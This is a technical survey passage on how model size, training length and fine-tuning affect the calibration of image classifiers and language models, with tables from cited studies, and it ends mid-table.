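Training can't raise a small network's confidence as far. If the network cannot avoid misclassifying 20% of its training images, raising its confidence above 0.8 on every image would increase its training loss, because the loss added by the errors would exceed the loss removed by the correct answers. A network large enough to fit every training image has no such limit. Weight decay can limit its confidence instead, because it penalizes large parameters, which large scores usually require.

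Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that, as predicted, log loss worsened late in training while accuracy improved. After 250 passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of ten, and test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, test log loss rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Someone who picks the most accurate version of such a network will therefore get one that is more overconfident than it had to be.

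### Temperature scaling

If the main fault is that all the scores are too large, dividing them by a single number should fix most of it. Temperature scaling does this after training. It replaces the softmax confidence with

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score of label $k$ and $T$, the temperature, is a positive number. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples outside the training set, and leave the network itself unchanged.

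For example, scores of 6, 3 and 0 give a confidence of 0.95. A temperature of 2 halves the scores to 3, 1.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 0.79. Dividing every score by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the answers and the accuracy don't change.

Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins before and after this correction.

| Network and dataset | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
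|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 0.049 | 0.020 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 22.3% | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reverses the ranking by size, giving the ResNet a lower ECE than LeNet. The ResNet's confidence was on the wrong scale but otherwise no less informative than LeNet's.

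More flexible corrections did no better than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which fits a table of numbers to recombine the scores of all the labels, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.255. With 100 labels, it had to fit about 10,000 numbers using only 5,000 images. Vector scaling, which allows a separate multiplier for each label, ended up with nearly equal multipliers and about the same ECE as temperature scaling.

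*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits log loss into two parts, much like the two parts of the Brier score. Calibration error is the loss that the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error is the loss that would remain. The paper uses the loss after temperature scaling as an estimate of refinement error. For the CIFAR-100 figures above, this gives an estimated calibration error of 0.01 and refinement error of 1.66 for LeNet, compared with 0.45 and 1.04 for the ResNet. The larger network was much better at telling the categories apart, but its calibration error offset most of that advantage in the total log loss.

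In a run with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reach their lowest points at different times during training, so the version of the model with the lowest total loss minimizes neither error. They recommend choosing the version with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, then applying that temperature. This gave lower test loss across several kinds of models and data.

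### Overconfidence without memorization

A network that fits its training data perfectly has an obvious route to overconfidence, but Bai and colleagues prove that a model can be overconfident long before that. They study logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability of "yes". They also give it ideal conditions: the true probabilities really do follow a logistic model, and there are many more training examples ($n$) than parameters ($d$). For any predicted probability $p$ above 0.5, the fitted model $\hat{f}$ is still overconfident by roughly

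$$p - P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{f} = p) \approx C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n},$$

where $C_p$ is positive. The result holds when $d$ and $n$ are both large and $d/n$ is small.

The overconfidence comes from noise in the training sample, which pushes the fitted weights away from the true ones. Among inputs with the same fitted score, the true scores are on average closer to zero, so the true probabilities are closer to 0.5. The true scores also vary, which lowers the average probability further because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1. For instance, true scores of 1 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, which average 0.84, but the average score of 2 corresponds to 0.88.

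Bai and colleagues checked the result in simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The fitted models were overconfident every time, and more so with fewer examples. A version of the model that chooses among several labels was also overconfident on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, although the theorem does not cover that case.

This is a second way that size can raise ECE. With a fixed amount of data, every added parameter raises $d/n$, even if the model is still far too small to memorize anything. However, the theorem assumes no regularization, and a penalty on large weights generally reduces the error. Overconfidence is also not inevitable. When Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with one they designed, they got slight underconfidence, but only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

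### Calibration on training and test data

Deep networks are much more complicated than logistic regression, and no comparable theorem covers them. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, look for regularities in experiments instead. They start from an inequality that is always true:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + \left|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\right|.$$

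They then report that, in networks trained on log loss, ECE on the training data is close to 0 throughout training, even while the network still makes many training errors. They also find that the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error. Test ECE is therefore at most about as large as the gap between test and training error.

To test this, they trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to tell cars from trucks. They used a set of five million synthetic images so that the supply would not run out. In one run, the network went through the same 10,000 images 100 times. Early on, test ECE was below 0.05 even though test error was above 20%. Later, the network fitted its training images almost perfectly, and test ECE rose close to test error. In the limit, such a network has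 a confidence of 1 on every test image, so its ECE equals its error rate.

In another run, the same kind of network saw new images on every pass, and its test ECE stayed low throughout. Size alone therefore does not make a network overconfident. In these experiments, networks became overconfident when they were large enough, and trained long enough on the same examples, to do much better on those examples than on new ones.

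The bound held for several convolutional and non-convolutional designs, but it is only an upper limit. If the ResNet from 2017 made almost no training errors on CIFAR-100, the bound on its ECE would be about 0.28, but its measured ECE was 0.165. A larger network can also have lower test error, which lowers the limit, so the bound does not imply that ECE keeps rising with size.

### A rise and a partial fall

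*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical analysis of a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so that only the second layer learns. With the best amount of regularization, the relationship between the network's calibration error and its number of parameters resembles double descent, a pattern in which a model's error rises and then falls again as the model grows.

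Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, found a rise and a partial fall in real networks. They trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the width within each of two designs: a plain convolutional network and MobileNetV2, which is designed to run on small devices with little computation. The table gives some of their results, averaged over five training runs per size.

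| Design | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| Plain | 307,000 | 66.5% | 0.073 |
| Plain | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
| Plain | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 0.016 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67.0% | 0.053 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 0.059 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 0.072 |

Over most of the range, larger networks had higher ECE, as in 2017, and the cause was again overconfidence. Where its ECE was highest, the plain network had an average confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.72. At the largest MobileNetV2 sizes, doubling the parameters barely changed accuracy but raised ECE by 0.013. The plain network's ECE fell after 1.2 million parameters. This fall has no established explanation, and it is unknown whether it would continue beyond 4.7 million parameters, the size of the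 largest plain network tested.

The smallest network's confidence was probably more reliable than Alnemari and colleagues suggest. They caution that its low ECE of 0.013 mostly reflects a match between its average confidence (0.425) and its accuracy (0.417), and not necessarily reliable confidence at each level. But they used 15 bins, and an ECE that low requires confidence and accuracy to be close in the bins that hold most of the answers. The network's confidence was also somewhat informative about which answers were correct, averaging 0.57 on correct answers and 0.32 on wrong ones.

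### The size trend in newer designs

CIFAR-100 networks train for many passes over a small set of images. By 2021, the leading image classifiers were first pretrained on millions of other images, and many no longer used convolutions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet. The families included vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, and BiT, which consists of heavily pretrained ResNets.

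These three families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the models from 2017, even before any correction. Within most families, larger models were still slightly less well calibrated than smaller ones. A large vision transformer had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.010 and 19.4% for a smaller one. Among BiT models with the most pretraining data, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.019 with 26 million parameters and 0.024 with 388 million. In one family, ResNeXt-WSL, larger models had lower ECE.

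Differences this small are sensitive to binning. Minderer and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, ECE varied almost linearly with error rate among BiT models, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. With many bins, chance adds more to the ECE of the less accurate models, which are usually the smaller ones. Their main results use 100 equal-mass bins. The finding that larger models have slightly higher ECE is therefore less certain than the finding that the effect is small.

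They also asked whether the difference would matter to someone who uses the model's answer when its confidence is high and otherwise pays a fixed cost to refer the case to a human. The largest BiT model led to lower costs than the smallest at every referral rate up to 70%. Its error rate was 8 percentage points lower, which outweighed a 0.009 increase in ECE.

The trend reversed when the test images differed from the training images. Minderer and colleagues tested models on versions of ImageNet with blur, compression and other damage at five levels of severity. Confidence usually falls too little on such images, so ECE rises for most models. ECE rose more slowly for larger models, and in most families the larger models had lower ECE on badly damaged images, especially after temperature scaling.

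Neither size nor pretraining explained the differences in calibration between model families. After temperature scaling, a small BiT model had practically the same ECE whether it had trained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Longer pretraining made BiT models more accurate but raised their ECE slightly. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT models, so Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters a great deal.

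### Newer models that are underconfident

The most accurate models of the next few years did not continue this improvement. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038), this time because it was underconfident. The same was true of BEiT and EVA. ECE alone does not distinguish this underconfidence from the overconfidence found in 2017.

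Temperature scaling also works for underconfident models, with a temperature below 1. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, compared with 0.021 for the vision transformer.

Hekler and colleagues list data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularization among the possible causes of the underconfidence, but they did not isolate the cause. Label smoothing, a regularization technique, trains a network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct label, so ever-larger scores no longer keep reducing the training loss. In the experiments of Minderer and colleagues, only one model family used label smoothing, and it was the only one that was strongly underconfident.

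Underconfidence can look like robustness. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. All the models were more confident relative to their accuracy on the new images, which moved the underconfident ones closer to calibration. Correcting the underconfidence on ordinary images removes this advantage. On the most severely damaged images, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

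These comparisons are between generations of models rather than sizes of the same model, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size. They show that the training method can reverse the direction of the calibration error. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then damaged the test images, ECE rose along with the error rate, as it does in older models. Because the designs were unchanged, they attributed the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to the training, particularly the extensive pretraining on similar images.

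## How pretraining on text changes the effect of size

The image classifiers of 2017 trained on the same small set of photographs hundreds of times. A language model trains on most of its pretraining text only once, so it has little chance to become much better at predicting that text than new text. Most comparisons of base models have found that larger models have about the same ECE as smaller ones, or a lower one. The main exceptions are comparisons involving long answers.

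### When a low log loss implies calibration

Expected log loss is lowest at the true probabilities, but no language model comes close to the true probabilities of all text. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) therefore look for a condition that an imperfect model can meet. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. The average log loss of these confidences is 0.696. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 lowers it to 0.673, without any further information about the questions. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement would lower its expected loss, even if a better model could achieve a much lower loss.

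Real models are at best nearly calibrated, so the useful version of this result concerns small savings. It also excludes abrupt relabellings, such as one that sends 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, because a network could not easily learn them. The change an adjustment makes to a prediction may vary no faster than the prediction itself. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in the Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve. For predictions of a yes/no outcome, such as whether an answer is right, Błasiok and colleagues prove that

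$$\text{smCE}^2 \le G \le 2\,\text{smCE},$$

where smCE is the smooth calibration error. If the model above gave 0.7 to all its answers, its smooth calibration error would be 0.1. Relabelling would lower its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24, so $G$ would be 0.01, the smallest value the theorem allows.

A similar result holds for log loss, with adjustments to the raw score instead of the probability. If no permitted adjustment can lower the log loss by more than $G_{\log}$, smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{G_{\log}/2}$. For example, if adjustments can lower the loss by at most 0.005, smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. The theorem does not limit exact ECE, which can jump when predictions barely change.

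These results concern the expected loss on new cases, so the networks of 2017 could minimize log loss on their training images and still be overconfident. Temperature scaling greatly lowered the 110-layer ResNet's log loss on test images, but it would not have helped on the training images, which the network already fitted closely. When a model sees each text once, an adjustment that lowers the training loss should also lower the loss on new text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also points out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls.

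Nobody has proved that pretraining leaves no simple adjustment that would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues argue that this is plausible, because a few extra layers can represent such an adjustment, and a developer who could lower the loss that easily would already have done so. They also prove that if training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of complexity, and any adjustment adds at most one unit, the model with the lowest penalized Brier score has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) similarly uses how much an adjustment could lower the loss to bound the error when the penalty is on squared weights.

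### How too little capacity can cause miscalibration

A model that is too simple can be miscalibrated even if it minimizes log loss on unlimited data. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, each case has one feature, $x$, and the two labels are equally common. The values of $x$ are spread evenly between −3 and 1 for cases with label 0, and between −1 and 3 for cases with label 1. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when $x$ is below −1, 0.5 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1.

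Logistic regression has to fit one S-shaped curve to all three regions. The curve rises through the middle region, where the true probability is flat, so its predictions there are too low on the left and too high on the right. Logistic regression could be perfectly calibrated by predicting 0.5 for every case, but the sloping curve has a lower log loss because it separates the labels better. A network with an extra layer could flatten the middle of the curve, which would lower both the loss and the calibration error.

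Here extra capacity improves calibration, the opposite of its effect in the 2017 experiments. But once a model can represent the simple adjustments, the theorem gives no reason to expect a larger model to be better calibrated.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Pretraining applies log loss to tokens, but users care about answers, and one answer can have many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* groups the possible responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The probability of a group is the total probability of its wordings, and the model's confidence is the probability of the most likely group.

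Suppose a model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.7, summed over all its wordings, on each of a set of questions, but only 60% of these answers are right. The model could lower its log loss by making every wording of that answer less likely. Because it generates one token at a time, it would have to start adjusting the probabilities at the first token. It can do this only if its internal calculations at that point already indicate how likely it is to end up giving that answer.

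The paper proves that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no reweighting of this type lowers its log loss. It also proves that the reweighting takes little extra computation if the probability of the favourite group is available at each step. The paper connects these results by assuming that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, an assumption with only partial theoretical support.

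This implies that a base model should be calibrated when the distribution of its own answers is easy to predict from the question alone, even if the correct answer is hard to identify. Calibration may fail when the model reasons step by step, because its final answer then depends on text it has not yet written. Model size is not part of the condition for calibration, but it could matter indirectly by making the distribution easier to predict.

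### Multiple-choice questions

In 2020 the largest publicly available language model was T5, with 11 billion parameters. It learned by filling in missing pieces of web text, an objective that also rewards low log loss. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, compared T5 with a 3-billion-parameter version. They also tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets, at both sizes. For each question they computed the probability of every candidate answer and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one.

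| Model and test | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 11B | ECE, 3B | ECE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, several multiple-choice tests | 31.3% | 35.9% | 0.231 | 0.206 |
| T5, a harder test | 26.8% | 27.4% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA, several multiple-choice tests | 76.9% | 81.6% | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| UnifiedQA, a harder test | 43.7% | 47.9% | 0.222 | 0.175 |

The larger model had lower ECE in all four comparisons. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with the 2017 result and suggest that a language model, unlike a ResNet on CIFAR-100, is not limited by a shortage of training data. They compute ECE over all the candidate answers, not just the one the model chose, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for image classifiers. Even the 11-billion-parameter models were far from calibrated on the harder test.

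Part of the larger model's advantage came from how its confidence was scaled. After further fine-tuning to separate right answers from wrong ones, UnifiedQA's ECE on the harder test was 0.144 at 3 billion parameters and 0.107 at 11 billion. Temperature scaling lowered these to 0.075 and 0.098, making the smaller model the better calibrated of the two. The temperatures came from other question sets, so this reversal may only mean that the smaller model's temperature happened to transfer better.

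Kadavath and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes in 2022, using four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens. The tests included every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of language tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They computed ECE from the probability of the most likely answer letter, with ten equal-mass bins.

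In almost all cases, larger models had lower ECE. ECE also fell when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none, and the lettered format gave better calibration than BIG-Bench's default format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave that option too little probability, and 20 examples in the prompt did not fix this.

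The size trend also appeared on true-or-false questions about proposed answers to BIG-Bench problems. The largest model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. It did worse when judging its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, it usually gave "true" a probability close to 50%, and these probabilities were poorly calibrated.

The larger models in these comparisons were also more accurate, which can itself change ECE. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found a case where accuracy hardly changed with size. They tested Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained every model on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes cannot come from the data.

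On MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, all eight models were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Their ECE still fell with each increase in size. The larger models' confidences were lower and more tightly clustered, which Zhu and colleagues take as a possible sign that larger models are more aware of what they cannot do.

A simpler explanation is that the larger models gave more equal probabilities to the four letters. If a model is right 26% of the time and overconfident at every confidence level, lowering its average confidence from 45% to 30% cuts its ECE from 0.19 to 0.04, even if its confidence contains no information about which answers are right. The Pythia result is good evidence that larger models can be less overconfident at the same accuracy, but it does not show that their confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

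### Ordinary text and the length of training

The effect of size was much smaller on the task that Pythia was trained for. Zhu and colleagues had each model predict a randomly chosen token in 100,000 samples of held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's pretraining dataset. ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and the smallest and largest models differed little. In another test, the models had to produce the first token of a name, such as that of a person or place, in Wikipedia text. Accuracy and calibration both improved more clearly with size on this test.

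Size made little difference on ordinary text, where even a 70-million-parameter model was fairly well calibrated, and more difference on facts and exam questions. Small models may already be nearly as well calibrated as possible on ordinary text but handle the lettered format badly. Kadavath and colleagues found that solved examples helped, which fits this explanation, but neither study isolates the cause.

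Training for longer had a similar effect to adding parameters. Zhu and colleagues followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through pretraining and found that ECE on ordinary text dropped very early, then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be calibrated long before it has learned most of what it will learn, which is consistent with the theory of simple adjustments. On MMLU, ECE kept falling for most of the run but rose at the final checkpoint. This could be an early sign of overfitting, but there were no later checkpoints to confirm it.

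Three other families, Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, also improved steadily with size. The original LLaMA family did not follow the trend consistently. Only a few sizes of these models were available, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that factors other than size may influence the trend.

### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests models on open-ended questions, which they must answer in their own words rather than by picking from a list. It reports more than 650 experiments with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Each prompt included five solved examples and asked for one of three kinds of answer: a word or short phrase, a full sentence,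 or step-by-step reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error did not depend significantly on size, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer had low error. The researchers also plotted calibration error against accuracy, which they used as a substitute for scale because developers often do not publish how they trained their models. They found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy for base models that answered directly.

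This differs from the falling ECE on multiple-choice tests, and the paper attributes the difference to the type of calibration. For multiple choice, the model must attach its probabilities to the right letters, which small models may do poorly. Counting sampled answers doesn't involve letters. The error measures also differ, with SmoothECE used here and binned ECE used for multiple choice. Since the small models were already well calibrated over meanings, larger ones had little room to improve.

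Step-by-step reasoning changed calibration more than size did. Base models were calibrated on the mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned first. On the easier problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but its share of the responses was well below 100%.

The researchers also tested the proposed cause. They added a small set of trainable parameters to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and trained each model to predict the distribution of its own final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict also had lower calibration error. This is a correlation across model sizes and answer styles on a single dataset of school mathematics problems, but it matches the theory's prediction.

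The theory assumes that test questions resemble the pretraining text. Log loss rewards a model for matching that text, whether or not the text is true. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same misconception, a model that predicts their text well can be confident and wrong. The paper names TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where calibration could fail for this reason. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could be well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, but their models saw the possible answers before choosing.

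### Long answers and a small model with low ECE

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, found a less consistent benefit from size. They tested models on answers ranging from a few words to a paragraph, and calculated confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For paragraphs, they used one language model to extract the individual claims and find the words that expressed each one, and another to check the claims against Wikipedia. One paragraph-level task asked for a list of answers, which the researchers checked against a reference list instead.

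The table averages their ECE results over three tasks with short phrases, two with sentences and three with paragraphs or lists.

| Base model | Parameters | Phrases | Sentences | Paragraphs and lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 0.056 | 0.052 | not tested |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.211 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.181 |
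| LLaMA | 30 billion | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.179 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.168 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.162 |

Within each LLaMA family, larger models had lower average ECE on phrases. On longer answers, average ECE rose slightly with size in the original LLaMA family and fell slightly in Llama 2. The effect of size varied widely between tasks. From 13 billion to 30 billion parameters, LLaMA's ECE rose from 0.123 to 0.169 on one set of short factual questions and fell from 0.133 to 0.052 on another.

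Several features of the tests make small differences hard to interpret. The two sentence-level tests had only 420 and 293 questions, too few for binned ECE to be reliable. The researchers also stored the 30-billion-parameter model's weights at reduced precision to save memory, so it differed from the smaller models in more than size. The geometric mean is also sensitive to wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as short ones when grouped by meaning, so some of the calibration problems with longer answers may come from how Liu and colleagues measured confidence.

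GPT2-XL had much lower ECE than the larger models, but it answered very few questions correctly. On one set of factual questions, only 6.2% of the more confident half of its answers were right, compared with 46.6% for the largest LLaMA model. If its less confident answers were no more accurate, its overall accuracy was at most 6.2%, and a model that got the same questions right but always gave a confidence of 0 would have an ECE of at most 0.062. GPT2-XL's ECE was 0.045. Its low confidence was appropriate, but it is much easier to achieve a low ECE by giving low confidence to answers that are nearly all wrong than by answering many questions correctly and recognizing which answers are wrong. GPT2-XL also comes from a different family with different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

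### Entropy in generated text

The tests so far concern answers that are right or wrong. A story has no single correct continuation, but a model's uncertainty about what comes next can still be too high or too low. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's log loss with its entropy. Both are averages of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. Log loss is the average over text written by people, and entropy is the average over text the model generates itself. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. If log loss is 2.5 per token and entropy is 3.0, the generated text is too random, and the calibration error is 0.5.

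In one study, four families of base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy was higher than log loss, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. A model always predicts the next token of existing text in pretraining, but when it generates text it has to continue its own, including any odd choices, and each odd choice makes further ones more likely.

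To measure the effect of size, Cao and colleagues fitted a power law:

$$\text{error} \approx C \cdot N^{b},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $C$ is a constant and $b$ is the scaling exponent. An exponent of 0 means that size has no effect, and a more negative exponent means that the error shrinks faster. The exponents were around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code.

| Exponent | Error after a tenfold increase in size | Increase in size needed to halve the error |
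|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 89% of the original | about 1,000,000 times |
| −0.10 | 79% of the original | about 1,000 times |
| −0.30 | 50% of the original | about 10 times |

Going from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters would reduce the error by about 22% with an exponent of −0.05 and by about 77% with an exponent of −0.3.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference between text and code with a simplified model in which a generator's output becomes more random after it produces a word that appeared only once in its training data. In natural language, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, where $r$ is its rank in order of frequency and $\alpha$ is close to 1. The chance of producing a word seen only once is then proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the amount of training data. For $\alpha = 1.5$, the value they measured for code, the exponent is about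 −0.33. For $\alpha$ near 1, the exponent is close to 0 and the chance barely falls as $m$ grows, because more training text keeps introducing new rare words.

These predictions are fairly close to the measured exponents, but three datasets are not enough to establish the relationship. On text, the exponents also differed by model family, at about 0 for Pythia and Llama 2 and about −0.13 for the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families benefited from a late stage of pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but most developers have not published enough detail to check this.

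A model can be well calibrated by ECE but poorly calibrated by entropy calibration. ECE compares confidence with correctness, usually after a prompt written by people. Entropy calibration requires no correct answers and compares the model's average log loss with its average entropy, which is measured as the model continues its own earlier output. Zhu and colleagues found an ECE below 0.1 for every size of Pythia when it predicted the next token of human text. When Pythia generated long passages, its entropy drifted away from its log loss, by about as much in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

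## Fine-tuning on small labelled datasets: where larger models often have higher ECE

Fine-tuning can recreate the conditions of the 2017 image experiments. After several passes over a few thousand labelled examples, a large pretrained model gets nearly all of them right. From then on, log loss on those examples can fall only if the model becomes more confident, as the ResNets did. Researchers also fine-tune models this way in weak-to-strong experiments, including those with GPT-2 and Pythia students.

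The objective does not explain the higher ECE, because pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning both minimize log loss. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore predicts calibration after either. But after several passes over a small dataset, a low training loss no longer implies a low loss on new cases.

Fine-tuning may also damage the calibration a model gained in pretraining. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) tested RoBERTa, a model pretrained to fill in hidden words, and found it well calibrated at that task. The paper argues that fine-tuning all of the model's parameters makes it lose the features that gave it this calibration.

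The first results for fine-tuned language models were encouraging. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT on three tasks. Both were calibrated on test data from the same source as the training data, and on data from other sources they were much better calibrated than models without pretraining. Neither result shows how calibration changes with the size of the pretrained model.

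### BERT at five sizes

*On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) compared five versions of BERT with between 4 million and 110 million parameters. They differ in depth and width but share the same design and pretraining data. Dan and Roth fine-tuned each one on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another.

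The table averages the results over the six tasks. For the last column, the models were trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, and tested on MNLI, which covers the same task using many kinds of speech and writing.

| Version | Layers | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 78.3% | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.196 |
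| Mini | 4 | 82.7% | 0.046 | 0.018 | 0.156 |
| Small | 4 | 84.2% | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.146 |
| Medium | 8 | 85.3% | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.154 |
| Base | 12 | 87.2% | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.073 |

On familiar data, average ECE rises as model size increases up to Small, then partly falls back. Base had higher ECE than Tiny on four tasks, by only 0.001 on one of them, and lower ECE on the two paraphrase-detection tasks. Dan and Roth conclude that the smaller models are about as well calibrated as Base, and sometimes better. Their conclusion is fair, but it is weaker than the 2017 result. Temperature scaling removes most of the difference in calibration between the models.

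Some of the variation is probably noise. The grammar test had 532 sentences and the sentiment test 911, too few for a reliable binned ECE. Dan and Roth averaged over five training runs, but every run used the same test sentences, so averaging does not reduce the noise from the small test sets.

The training sets were also larger than "small" suggests, ranging from 8,551 sentences for grammar to 549,368 sentence pairs for SNLI. Each model made two to four passes over the data. A model is unlikely to memorize half a million sentence pairs in so few passes, which may partly explain why model size has such a modest effect.

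Dan and Roth also tested ALBERT, which has the same depth and width as BERT Base but only 12 million parameters, because all its layers share one set. The two models had the same average accuracy (87.2%), but ALBERT had a lower average ECE (0.030, against 0.045 for Base). The smaller parameter count could explain the difference, but so could ALBERT's separate pretraining.

The larger models were better calibrated on shifted data. From SNLI to MNLI, Tiny's accuracy fell 34 percentage points and Base's only 19, and Tiny's confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. Label smoothing reversed this order too, giving an ECE on MNLI of 0.037 for Tiny and 0.050 for Base. In a second test, from Quora questions to Twitter paraphrases, ECE with label smoothing was 0.051 for Tiny and 0.071 for Base.

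### Base and large versions of five models

BERT might be unusual, so *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) compared the base and large versions of five models: BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The base versions have 109 to 140 million parameters and the large ones 335 to 350 million. The researchers trained each model for up to five passes over the training data and repeated every run with six random seeds.

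| Task | Training examples | Familiar test data | Shifted test data | Larger models' ECE, familiar | Larger models' ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
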